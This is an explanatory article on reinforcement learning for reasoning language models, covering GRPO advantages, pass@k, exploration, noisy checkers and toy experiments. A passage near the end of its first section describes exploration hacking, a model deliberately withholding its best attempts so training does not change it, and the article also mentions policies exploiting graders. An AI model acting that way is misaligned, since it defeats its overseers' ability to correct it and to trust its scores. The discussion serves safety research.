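# Structured exploration in reinforcement learning for language models trained with weak supervision

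## How reinforcement learning teaches a language model to reason

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a checker scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely. Since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, reinforcement learning has been the central stage in building "reasoning" models, which work through mathematics, programming or science problems in writing before they answer.

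Two things limit what a model can learn this way. The score may be a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. Researchers call this weak supervision. The model also learns only from solutions it writes, so training cannot reinforce a good method the model never tries. Structured exploration is a general term for methods that steer what the model tries during training, such as giving bonuses for unusual answers or hints on hard problems. Steering a model towards unfamiliar solutions helps only if the score separates the good ones from the bad.

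### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule for choosing actions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the language model as the policy. Each token is an action, and the situation in which the model acts is the problem plus everything it has written so far. The policy is therefore a probability distribution over whole texts, and the model may produce different solutions when given the same problem twice.

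Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's training, after pre-training on a huge body of text and usually some imitation of worked solutions. In a report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model, Microsoft AI (2026) writes that these earlier stages give a model broad knowledge and predictive skill but leave open how it should behave, handle long tasks or use computation while answering. The *base model* is the model at the start of reinforcement learning, and it is usually less raw than its name suggests. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, doubts that any base model with almost no ability to reason in writing still exists, since developers now mix reasoning examples into the earlier stages.

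A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a problem, including both the reasoning and the answer. An *outcome reward* is a score that depends only on the final answer, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. When a program checks the answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the best-known demonstration, *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) took a pre-trained model, skipped the usual imitation stage, and rewarded correct answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems. For mathematics, a program compared the answer in a marked box with the known one; for code, it ran tests. A second reward, with the same weight, went to rollouts that put their reasoning between the required tags, but neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students,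 from 15.6% to 77.9%. The solutions of the trained model, R1-Zero, also grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts.

DeepSeek-AI used such a simple reward to avoid reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing the task. A learned model that grades reasoning gives a richer signal, but the company had seen policies exploit such graders in large training runs.

### One update, step by step

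R1-Zero's training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO evaluates each rollout relative to the other rollouts for the same problem.

Take one problem and let the policy write eight solutions. Suppose one is correct and seven are wrong, so that the rewards are a single 1 and seven 0s. The training program now computes an *advantage* for each rollout, a measure of how much better it did than the group as a whole:

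advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

One of the eight rollouts is correct, so the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125. The standard deviation measures how far the rewards spread around that mean. For rewards of 0 and 1, it equals the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.331. The correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones has an advantage of −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero.

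The program then uses the advantages to update the model. For each token in a rollout, it calculates how to change the parameters to make that token more probable, and multiplies this change by the advantage. A token therefore becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, explains that this is the core of every "policy gradient" method. The program averages the changes over all rollouts and problems in the batch and takes one small step. Clipping helps keep the step small by removing the incentive to move a token's probability far from what it was when the policy wrote the rollout. A penalty (the KL term, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence) also discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy. The updated policy then writes new rollouts, and the process repeats.

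Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with right-or-wrong rewards, one problem's contribution to the update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between two averages. One is the average direction that favours the correct rollouts, and the other is the average direction that favours the wrong ones. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.33. With four successes and four failures, it would be 0.5, the maximum. So a problem contributes most when the policy solves it about half the time, though a lone success still carries far more weight than any other single rollout in its group.

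In the outcome-reward version of GRPO, every token in the correct rollout has the same advantage of +2.65, whether it belongs to the decisive step, an aside or a mistake that didn't affect the answer. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4. An outcome reward on the 16/64 problem reinforces the crossing-out as much as it would reinforce real division. Over many problems the good method should win because it fails less often, but only if some of the problems expose the bad method and the policy sometimes uses the good one. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step with a learned grader, which did better than the outcome-only version on two benchmarks. This requires a grader that can judge steps, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that even a carefully annotated dataset of step-by-step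 judgements had about 20% of its labels wrong.

R1-Zero's training took 16 rollouts on each of 32 problems per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Later runs have been much larger. In December 2026, Lambert put large runs at more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks at a time, over roughly a million training environments. One model, Beam, used more than 100 million rollouts and over 1.7 times as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, compared with about 5% as many for R1. Rollouts have also become longer. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces Microsoft AI figures in which the median software-engineering rollout lasts 93 minutes and 249 turns.

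### When every attempt fails

Now suppose that all eight solutions are wrong. Every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0. Calculating the advantages would mean dividing 0 by 0, so the training program sets all eight to 0 instead. The rewards from this problem then don't change the model at all, even to make it less likely to repeat the same wrong solutions.

A group of eight correct solutions has the same effect, but in that case the model had little left to learn. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) singles out the all-failed group as the important case because the policy has produced no correct solution for an outcome reward to reinforce.

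If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the rollouts in a group of G all succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, that probability is less than 1% when the model solves the problem half the time, 66% when its success rate is 5%, and 92% when its success rate is 1%. At the two lower rates, the rollouts almost always all fail. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which other researchers had recorded 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. Even with groups of 64, 17% would give none.

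Larger groups therefore help, but they take more computation. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem with a 50% success rate needs 11 rollouts to deliver 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give, and a problem with a 5% success rate needs 69. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, instead discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward and draws replacements. This reserves updates for problems with mixed results, but it doesn't help with a problem that the policy never solves. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), which studies how to choose training problems, states that "no sampler can create a gradient on a prompt with p = 0", where p is the policy's success rate on that prompt.

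In practice, it is hard to identify the problems that give no training signal at any group size. Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 attempts on 4% of the Big-Math problems, and Bay and Yearick count these among them. But if the model's true success rate on a problem were 1%, it would still fail all 64 attempts about half the time. Some of that 4% is probably very hard for the model, and some of it impossible. More attempts will eventually solve the very hard problems, but the impossible ones require a change in what the model tries.

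There is some evidence that unsolved problems hold training back. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked two versions of GRPO across training checkpoints and found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance. This correlation doesn't establish that unsolved problems are the cause, because a model that improves for any reason leaves fewer problems unsolved.

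Longer tasks take more compute per attempt, but the reward for each attempt carries no more information. A pass-or-fail result on a task with even odds carries one bit. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that the reward provides less than one bit per million tokens on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. This relies on a guess that a model writes around a million tokens on each task, but the estimate would have to be off by several orders of magnitude for the reward to provide much information per token.

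### Pass@k, or how a model can improve and narrow at once

A model that samples its answers can solve a problem on one try and fail on the next, so the usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@16 is closer to a measure of which problems the model can solve at all, since one correct answer in sixteen is enough. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The score on a test is the average over its problems.

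The two ends of this scale can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might solve each of the two problems on a test 30% of the time. If training then favours an approach that works on the first problem but fails on the second, the model could end up solving the first 90% of the time and the second never.

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
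| 2 | 0.51 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model is clearly better. With two, it is slightly worse than the base model, and with sixteen, the base model solves almost everything while the trained model solves only half. Measuring only accuracy would miss this decline. The training may well be a success for a user who wants one answer, but it makes further training harder because the problem at 0% now produces only all-failed groups, so its rewards can no longer bring back the lost approach.

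*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, reported a milder pattern. On two mathematics benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over K answers but not pass@K. The paper suggested that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without improving its underlying ability. Later researchers call this *sharpening*. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* offered a more hopeful hypothesis, that reinforcement learning without human examples could produce new kinds of reasoning. Its headline AIME result, a large rise in pass@1, is compatible with either account.

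### Exploration, and the weakness of plain sampling

*DeepSeekMath* suggested that its pass@K may have stayed flat because training relied on simple random sampling to generate attempts. This explanation concerns *exploration*, which in reinforcement learning means trying outputs that the current policy does not already favour, to learn whether they earn reward. Every rollout involves some exploration because the policy draws its tokens at random. The amount depends on how spread out the probabilities are, and the standard measure of this is *entropy*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of its next token, 0.47 bits when it chooses between two tokens at 90% and 10%, and 1 bit when the two are equally likely.

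The simplest way to get more variety is to raise the *temperature*, which flattens the probabilities before each draw. At a temperature of 2, a 90/10 choice becomes 75/25. But the flattening applies at every step, so errors become much more likely over a long solution. If a solution takes 50 steps, and at each one the model gives 90% to the right token and 10% to a wrong one, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.9 to the power of 50, about one in 200. At a temperature of 2, it is 0.75 to the power of 50, about one in 1.8 million.

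If the model is instead wrong about one crucial step and gives the right move only a 10% chance, the higher temperature makes that move 2.5 times as likely. But it also makes errors a little more likely at each ordinary step, and five such steps are enough to cancel the gain.

Real solutions are less uniform than this, since most tokens in a calculation are close to certain and models often recover from slips. But it is still generally true, as Yang and colleagues note in their survey, that the chance of sampling a correct solution shrinks exponentially with the length of the reasoning, so undirected sampling gets worse as problems get harder. They also report that entropy is concentrated in certain places, and is higher for tokens that plan or change direction than for tokens that carry out a step already chosen. A rule that branches at the high-entropy tokens could in principle vary the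 approach without varying the arithmetic.

Solutions can vary in wording without varying in method. A model can write a hundred solutions that differ in every sentence but all set up the same wrong equation. Yang and colleagues argue that most existing exploration methods work at the level of tokens or local decisions and do little to ensure that the attempts follow different strategies. The attempts also tend to become less varied as training proceeds and the policy grows more confident.

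Structured exploration replaces some of the randomness in sampling with a rule about what to try. The rule may use a bonus, a branching point, a prescribed strategy, a hint or a schedule of extra attempts. These methods leave the reward unchanged, except when they add a bonus to it, so they don't guarantee that the solutions they find are sound.

### Weak supervision and reliable reasoning

Reliable answer keys exist for only some of the tasks people want these models to do. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) study three ways the training signal can fall short. Data may be scarce, with perhaps only a handful of problems that have known answers. Rewards may be noisy because some answers in the key are wrong. Or there may be no key, so training relies on a *proxy reward*, which a program computes without the true answer, such as agreement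 with the majority of the model's own samples. More broadly, weak supervision also includes judgements from a person or model less capable than the one being trained, and even the accurate outcome reward in the GRPO example, because that reward doesn't check the reasoning.

Weak supervision puts *reliable reasoning* at risk. A model reasons reliably if it repeatedly reaches correct answers, by steps that support them, on problems it did not meet in training. Sampling many answers to the same problem tests whether the model is consistently correct. Rahman and colleagues average accuracy over 16 answers per problem, so one lucky answer has little effect. New problems, preferably including some from another subject, test whether the skill carries over. The steps are the hardest part to check. Rahman and colleagues call the extent to which a model's intermediate steps logically support its final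 answer *reasoning faithfulness*, and neither pass@1 nor pass@k measures it. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid step, and would score perfectly on both measures.

This is of particular interest to alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend. An answer to a textbook problem is easy to check. A research plan or a large program is much harder to check, and harder still if the model has more expertise in the subject than its supervisor. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes scalable oversight as the task of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. It warns that a grader trained on flawed human judgements may come to approve work that is subtly wrong, and that a policy trained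 against that grader may learn to produce such work.

The same agenda also covers the possibility of exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately holds back its best attempts during training so that the training does not change it. In GRPO, the group would then lack the rollouts that would have earned a high advantage. AISI treats it as an open question whether models do this in practice, and it lists the entropy bonus, one of the field's oldest exploration methods, among the possible countermeasures to study.

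## What the mathematics says about rewarding only the final answer

If every rollout in a group fails, the model doesn't change, so learning from an outcome reward can't start until the policy reaches a success by chance. Researchers can calculate how likely that success is, which kind of reasoning it strengthens, and how much an unreliable checker distorts the result, if they simplify the language model enough. Some of these simplifications are harmless, but others don't hold for real models, and this changes the answer.

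### The chance of finding a success

If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the pass@k formula also gives the chance that a group of N rollouts contains at least one success:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.01, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one success 7.7% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 47% of the time. A 50% chance of at least one success takes 69 rollouts, and a 95% chance takes 299. When p is small, the number of rollouts needed grows in proportion to 1/p, so a problem with one-tenth the success rate needs about ten times as many.

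Raising the success rate p, like raising the number of rollouts N, increases the chance of at least one success. If a hint lifts p from 1% to 10%, that chance rises from 7.7% to 57% in a group of eight rollouts. Without the hint, reaching 57% would take about 84 rollouts.

The formula assumes that p is constant, but p can change during training. If p stayed at 1%, ten visits to the same problem with eight rollouts each would give a 55% chance of at least one success. Between visits, training on related problems may raise p, or the policy's outputs may become less varied and lower it.

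Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO mathematically and confirm that a problem with a success rate of p = 0 stays unsolved however long training runs. Their model treats each problem separately, but a real language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning to solve one can make another solvable. The softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, never outputs an exact zero, but a success rate of one in a billion is effectively zero for any affordable training run.

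The formula also counts every rewarded rollout as a success, however bad the reasoning.

### Which successful method grows

Suppose the policy has several methods, or paths, for solving a family of problems. Path i has a score s_i, and the softmax makes its probability q_i equal to e^(s_i) divided by the sum of the same expression over all paths. Let r_i be the path's success rate across the training problems. The policy's mean reward, r_mean, is then the sum of q_i × r_i over all paths. To raise the mean reward as fast as possible, the training program should change each score in proportion to

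q_i (r_i − r_mean)

The change for a path is positive if its reward r_i is above the average r_mean and negative if it is below. Because this difference is multiplied by q_i, the change is larger for paths that the policy already uses often. Rad and colleagues derive the same expression for GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation rescales every path's change by the same factor.

Suppose the policy uses a flawed shortcut 20% of the time, and the shortcut gives the right answer on 60% of problems. The policy uses a sound method 5% of the time, and that method gives the right answer on 95% of problems. Everything else the policy tries fails, so the mean reward is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.1675.

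| Path | q | r | r − r_mean | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed shortcut | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.4325 | +0.0865 |
| Sound method | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.7825 | +0.0391 |
| Everything else | 0.75 | 0 | −0.1675 | −0.1256 |

The shortcut's score grows about 2.2 times as fast as the sound method's because the policy uses the shortcut four times as often, which outweighs the sound method's much higher accuracy. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a blog post on how a model's starting probabilities shape its training, calls this kind of effect "rich-get-richer dynamics".

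If training followed the exact gradient, the sound method would still win. Early on, both methods grow at the expense of the failing paths, and the shortcut's lead widens from four to one to almost seven to one. By then the policy uses the shortcut about 73% of the time and the sound method about 11%. The mean reward has risen to 0.54, so the shortcut is barely better than average, while the sound method is still well above it. The lead now shrinks. Once the mean reward passes 0.60 the shortcut is below average and its own score starts to fall. The sound method overtakes it after about three times as much training as the lead took to peak. (These figures come from stepping the formula forward with all the failing paths lumped together.)

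Real training estimates the gradient from a few rollouts. At the start of the example, 66% of groups of eight don't contain the sound method, and those groups provide no evidence in its favour. When both methods appear in a group and both get the right answer, GRPO gives them the same advantage. The gap between 95% and 60% appears only in the average over many groups.

Meanwhile, chance shifts the probabilities. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population, and calculate that the random part of each update shrinks with the square root of the group size. If bad luck lowers the sound method's probability to 0.1%, the method will appear in fewer than one in 100 groups of eight, and training may well end before it recovers. Training on the exact gradient can't lose a method this way because that gradient includes every path, however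 rare.

If the training set contained only problems like 16/64, where crossing out the sixes works, the shortcut would succeed 100% of the time, and even the exact gradient would favour it over a method that is right 95% of the time. Rad and colleagues analyse the case where several paths are always right. The path that is most probable at the start ends up with all the probability, and the reward never brings the others back.

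This gives a fairly precise reason to steer exploration. In the example, raising the sound method's starting probability to only about 10.4%, by taking probability from the failing paths, makes its score grow as fast as the shortcut's. At 15%, it grows 1.5 times as fast. Doubling or tripling the use of a rare good method could therefore reverse the early direction of training without changing the reward.

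A different update rule could also favour the sound method. Rad and colleagues show that the factor q_i disappears if each update maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy, measured by KL divergence. A path's growth then depends only on r_i − r_mean, and the sound method would grow 1.8 times as fast as the shortcut from the first step. The usual KL penalty in GRPO instead pulls the model towards a fixed reference copy.

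### Do methods behave like separate paths?

Each update to a language model changes parameters that all its solutions share, rather than a separate score for each method, so reinforcing one rollout also makes others more or less likely. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) measure this in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* by calculating how much a small update in favour of one rollout would change the log-probability of another. They define a strategy as a set of rollouts that respond to updates in nearly the same way. On correct solutions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote for the MATH-500 benchmark, updates for one solution strongly raised the log-probability of others that used the same method, but had a weak or negative effect on solutions that used a different method. This gives some support for treating methods as competing units, though a language model sorted the solutions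 into methods.

Huang and colleagues then prove that, with high probability, GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, shift nearly all of the model's probability on a problem to a single strategy after a number of training steps much smaller than the rollout length in tokens. The proof requires large training and test sets drawn from the same source, test accuracy that stays strictly between 0 and 1, and a learning rate η for which 1/η is much larger than the rollout length and much smaller than its cube. A learning rate of one in a million with rollouts of 1,000 tokens would meet the learning-rate condition.

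They also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't always prevent this, because a large enough reward gap between the best and second-best strategies outweighs the penalty. Another theorem gives a lower bound on the number of usable strategies a model needs across a whole test set to reach a given accuracy. Huang and colleagues argue that the two tendencies must eventually conflict, and offer this as an explanation for runs in which accuracy rises for a long time and then suddenly falls.

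The theorem about concentration does not establish which strategy survives. That strategy could be the shortcut or the sound method, because the theorem's definition sorts rollouts by how they respond to updates, regardless of whether the reasoning is valid.

The same kind of question arises for any habit a model might pick up in training, including unwanted ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on December 3 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It aims to replace the mostly verbal arguments about why misaligned traits spread with measurements that researchers can compare and test. The team tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines. If it proves reliable,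 developers could trace an unwanted trait to the pressure behind it and change that pressure, instead of training against the trait itself.

### When the checker makes mistakes

So far the reward has always matched the answer. Suppose instead that the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability f (a false positive) and rejects a right one with probability m (a false negative). A rollout that is correct with probability p then has an expected reward of p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f, which rearranges to

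f + (1 − f − m)p

If f + m is less than 1, a more accurate policy still earns a higher reward on average. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, accuracies of 0%, 50% and 100% earn average rewards of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.80. The constant f doesn't affect the average direction of learning, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty checkers, points out that this leaves the true signal multiplied by 1 − f − m, a factor statisticians call Youden's index, or J. Noise of this kind shrinks every difference between paths by the same proportion, so the shortcut in the earlier example would still grow 2.2 times as fast as the sound method.

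Rad and colleagues work out that, over a whole training run, wrong solutions die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If J is zero, training drifts without direction. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python code with artificial errors in the reward. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

They summarise the result as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning without changing where it ends up, and estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the compute needed. Their formulas suggest that this estimate is too low for late in training. The error rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time with a perfect checker, but only in inverse proportion to training time if the checker produces any false negatives. At that stage, cutting the error rate by a factor of 100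 would take 10 times as much training with the perfect checker and 100 times as much with the noisy one.

Hard problems are also worse off than J suggests. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, with f = 0.05 and m = 0.10, then 0.9% of rollouts are correct and rewarded, and 4.95% are wrong and rewarded. About 85% of the rewarded rollouts are therefore wrong. J is still 0.85, and the average update points in the right direction. The false rewards do no lasting harm because they go to different wrong answers each time.

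That assumes the checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the checker's only error is that it always accepts one particular wrong solution. The policy writes the correct solution 1% of the time, the accepted wrong one 5% of the time, and rejected ones otherwise. The false positive rate is about 5%, there are no false negatives, and J is about 0.95, which looks excellent. But training always rewards both accepted solutions, so the wrong one's score grows five times as fast, and no later correction favours the right one. As the policy shifts towards the accepted error, the false positive rate climbs towards 100% and J falls towards zero. Because J depends on what the policy writes as well as on the checker, measuring it only once, before training, can be badly misleading.

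Experiments also show that the pattern of errors matters. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a simple task in which the researchers chose which errors the checker would make. Depending on the pattern, training was slow, plateaued early or collapsed, and neither the overall error rate nor J predicted which of these would happen.

Errors that arise naturally may be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with software tests that accepted some wrong programs but still separated right from wrong on average. Across three model families, wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common overall, which matches the theory's prediction for a positive J. Their share shrank in one family and stayed flat in the other two instead of dying out. Close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests still went to real bugs, and these were concentrated on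 particular tasks, so an average over all tasks would hide them.

*Checking the Checkers* adds that the definition of a false positive depends on the designer's goal. If the goal is valid reasoning, a right answer from flawed steps is a false positive even when the answer key is perfect. By that standard, the checker in the shortcut example rewards 12.6% of unsound rollouts and rejects 5% of sound ones, so J is 0.82. The shortcut still grows 2.2 times as fast at first. An outcome reward can therefore track sound reasoning well on average and still strengthen an unsound method for much of a training run.

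### Would rewarding each step be better?

Process supervision rewards good steps as well as good answers, but it needs a judge for every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, rewarding only the final answer needs no more data than process supervision, apart from factors that grow moderately with the number of steps.

Their method starts from a fixed collection of rollouts, each with only a total reward. It finds the per-step rewards that best fit those totals and then hands them to an ordinary learning algorithm as if they were real step-by-step judgements. The theorem limits the error in predicting the value of a new policy. Up to a constant, this error is at most

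H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of rollouts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a step in a given situation and how often that step appears in the data. If the new policy takes a step 100 times as often as it appears in the data, C is at least 100, and the same accuracy needs at least 100 times as many rollouts as at C = 1.

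C compares single steps, whereas earlier reasoning suggested that outcome rewards required coverage of entire rollouts. The ratio for an entire rollout can be exponentially larger. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 50 choices, the ratio for the whole sequence is 2^50, about a quadrillion.

Much of this saving may disappear for language models, because each situation includes every token so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Covering the last step then means covering the whole rollout, so the two measures of coverage become equal. The saving returns only if the analysis can treat different texts as the same situation, for example two derivations that have reached the same equation.

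The theorem also requires the true reward function to be among the candidates, and its final result, about the learned policy, requires the data to cover every policy the algorithm might choose. It concerns how much data is needed, so it gives no guarantee for GRPO or any other particular algorithm.

For reliable reasoning, the theorem's most important condition is that the total reward equals the sum of the true step rewards, including any penalties for invalid steps. An answer checker applies no such penalties. Jia and colleagues show that outcome rewards can stand in for step rewards when both measure the same thing, but an answer checker does not meet this condition if the designer cares whether each step is valid.

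Jia and colleagues also consider systems that can continue a partial solution many times to see how often it succeeds. The *advantage* of a step under a policy is how much the step improves the expected result compared with the policy's average choice. They prove that the advantage under any policy can serve as an optimal step reward. Using the expected result itself can lead to a worse policy. With either reward, a step that leads to right answers for bad reasons still gets credit.

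Coverage also limits what exploration can achieve. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) analyse a learner that samples from a base model. They prove that poor coverage of good responses need not increase the number of rewards the learner must collect, but does set a minimum on the computing time. The discovery formula shows why: a base model that writes a good response with probability p needs about 1/p attempts to produce one. Exploration can reduce the amount of feedback needed, but a good response must still be generated before it can be scored. The analysis uses a simplified model in which the scores are linear in the parameters. It also defines "good" as high-reward, so a base model can cover good responses thoroughly and still contain very little sound reasoning.

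### When answers alone can teach a procedure

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that, in at least one setting, rewarding only the final answer leads a model to reason step by step. They study a puzzle with two separate chains of n points each. The model sees a starting point and all the links in scrambled order, and must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. It writes one point at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward of 1 if that end is the right one.

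Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer (the neural network behind today's language models) with a fixed number of layers provably can't solve every version of the puzzle in a single step. With intermediate steps, even one layer is enough. But more than one procedure earns a high reward. A model that moves straight along the chain scores almost perfectly, and so does one that wanders back and forth on the right chain for a very long time before reaching the end.

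Training still finds the direct walk if enough of the puzzles start near the end of a chain. The training time grows with the square of the chain length, and the trained model can also handle longer walks than any in its training. If every puzzle starts far from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the chain length.

This failure happens even though correct answers are common. There are only two possible answers, so an untrained model is right about half the time, and groups of rollouts would contain plenty of rewards. These puzzles would therefore count as easy under the discovery formula. On a long walk, the model almost certainly jumps to a random place along the way, after which either end is equally likely. Taking one better step hardly changes the chance of a correct answer, so the reward carries almost no information about the steps.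 In contrast, on a puzzle that starts two steps from the end, a good step makes a correct answer much more likely.

The proof covers a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinear attention. Only part of the network learns, and it follows the exact gradient, so the theorem excludes the random losses that come from small groups. The base model must already be more likely to step forwards than backwards, so training amplifies a correct tendency instead of creating one. The theorem also requires a particular mix of easy and hard puzzles, but Ran-Milo and colleagues think this requirement is an artefact of the proof. The main results held in smaller experiments where they dropped most of the technical assumptions.

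They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on systems of equations in which each variable depends on others. They tested it on problems of difficulty 15:

| Training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| Difficulty 15 only | 52.9% |
| Difficulties 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Difficulties 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on problems slightly easier than those in the test worked far better than training at the test difficulty, but training only on very easy problems failed. In a further comparison, Ran-Milo and colleagues kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems the same. Including easy problems still helped substantially, so variety alone doesn't explain the benefit.

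In a version of the puzzle where the relevant variables formed a single chain, a language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions from the trained model traced the chain back and then calculated forwards. So in this case, rewarding only the final answer did teach sound steps. However, the puzzle favours this result because it has no rival method that, like the flawed shortcut, is common at the start of training and right most of the time.

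## Experiments in small artificial worlds

When a released model seems to gain a new method during reinforcement learning, it is hard to tell whether training created the method or only made it more common. Developers rarely publish the pre-training text, and a method that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples might appear in 100,000. Some researchers address this by inventing a small world and writing the training data themselves, so they know what the model has seen and how often. The worlds have to be simple, and many of the models are tiny.

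### The key and the hammer

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a text game about when to give up on a familiar tool. A locked chest blocks the exit of a room, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt produces only the word "nothing", which could mean bad luck or a changed lock.

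A working key fails k times in a row with probability 0.2^k. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lock has changed after k failures is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has time for only one more attempt, the hammer is the better choice once the probability exceeds 44%. The best policy is therefore to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

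A scripted Bayesian player generated 9 million games for pre-training. It updated its belief with the formula above and switched to the hammer with a probability equal to that belief. A transformer with 10.7 million parameters, trained only on these games, copied this behaviour almost exactly, choosing the hammer with a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning with a simplified GRPO changed these probabilities to 10% and 77%. Both moved towards the better choice, even though the key wins most games.

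To make the right action rare, the researchers added a second scripted player that keeps trying the key until it has failed four times, which is too late to win under the move limit used in reinforcement learning. They varied the share of games from each player to set how often players in the corpus switched after two failures, from once in 23 such decisions to once in 23,000. The same pattern held for nine test obstacles, each with its own usual tool, and for 30 others that filled out the pre-training games.

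In the setting where the model initially chose the hammer most often, it learned to switch from the key to the hammer in 21 of 30 training runs. When it initially chose the hammer once in 232 decisions or less often, it learned to switch in none of 90 runs. In those runs, training reduced the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half, because rollouts that used the key kept earning rewards.

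Across all the settings, the model learned to switch tools for none of the nine obstacles in 138 of 210 runs, for all nine in 53, and for only some in 19. In one run it never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general rule from its successes on other obstacles: "if the usual tool fails, try the other one". Such generalization can't happen in Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, which treats each problem separately.

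### Counting the groups that succeed

Two runs with the same settings could end differently, but Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found a way to predict, before training, how likely a run is to "take off", which they define as learning the switch for more than half of the nine obstacles. For each problem, they use the base model to calculate the chance q that one attempt switches after two or three failures and wins. The discovery formula converts q into the chance that a group contains at least one such win. Adding up this chance over every group in the run gives the expected number of successful groups. When that number is about 10, one run in ten takes off. The share rises to half at about 35 and nine in ten at about 80.

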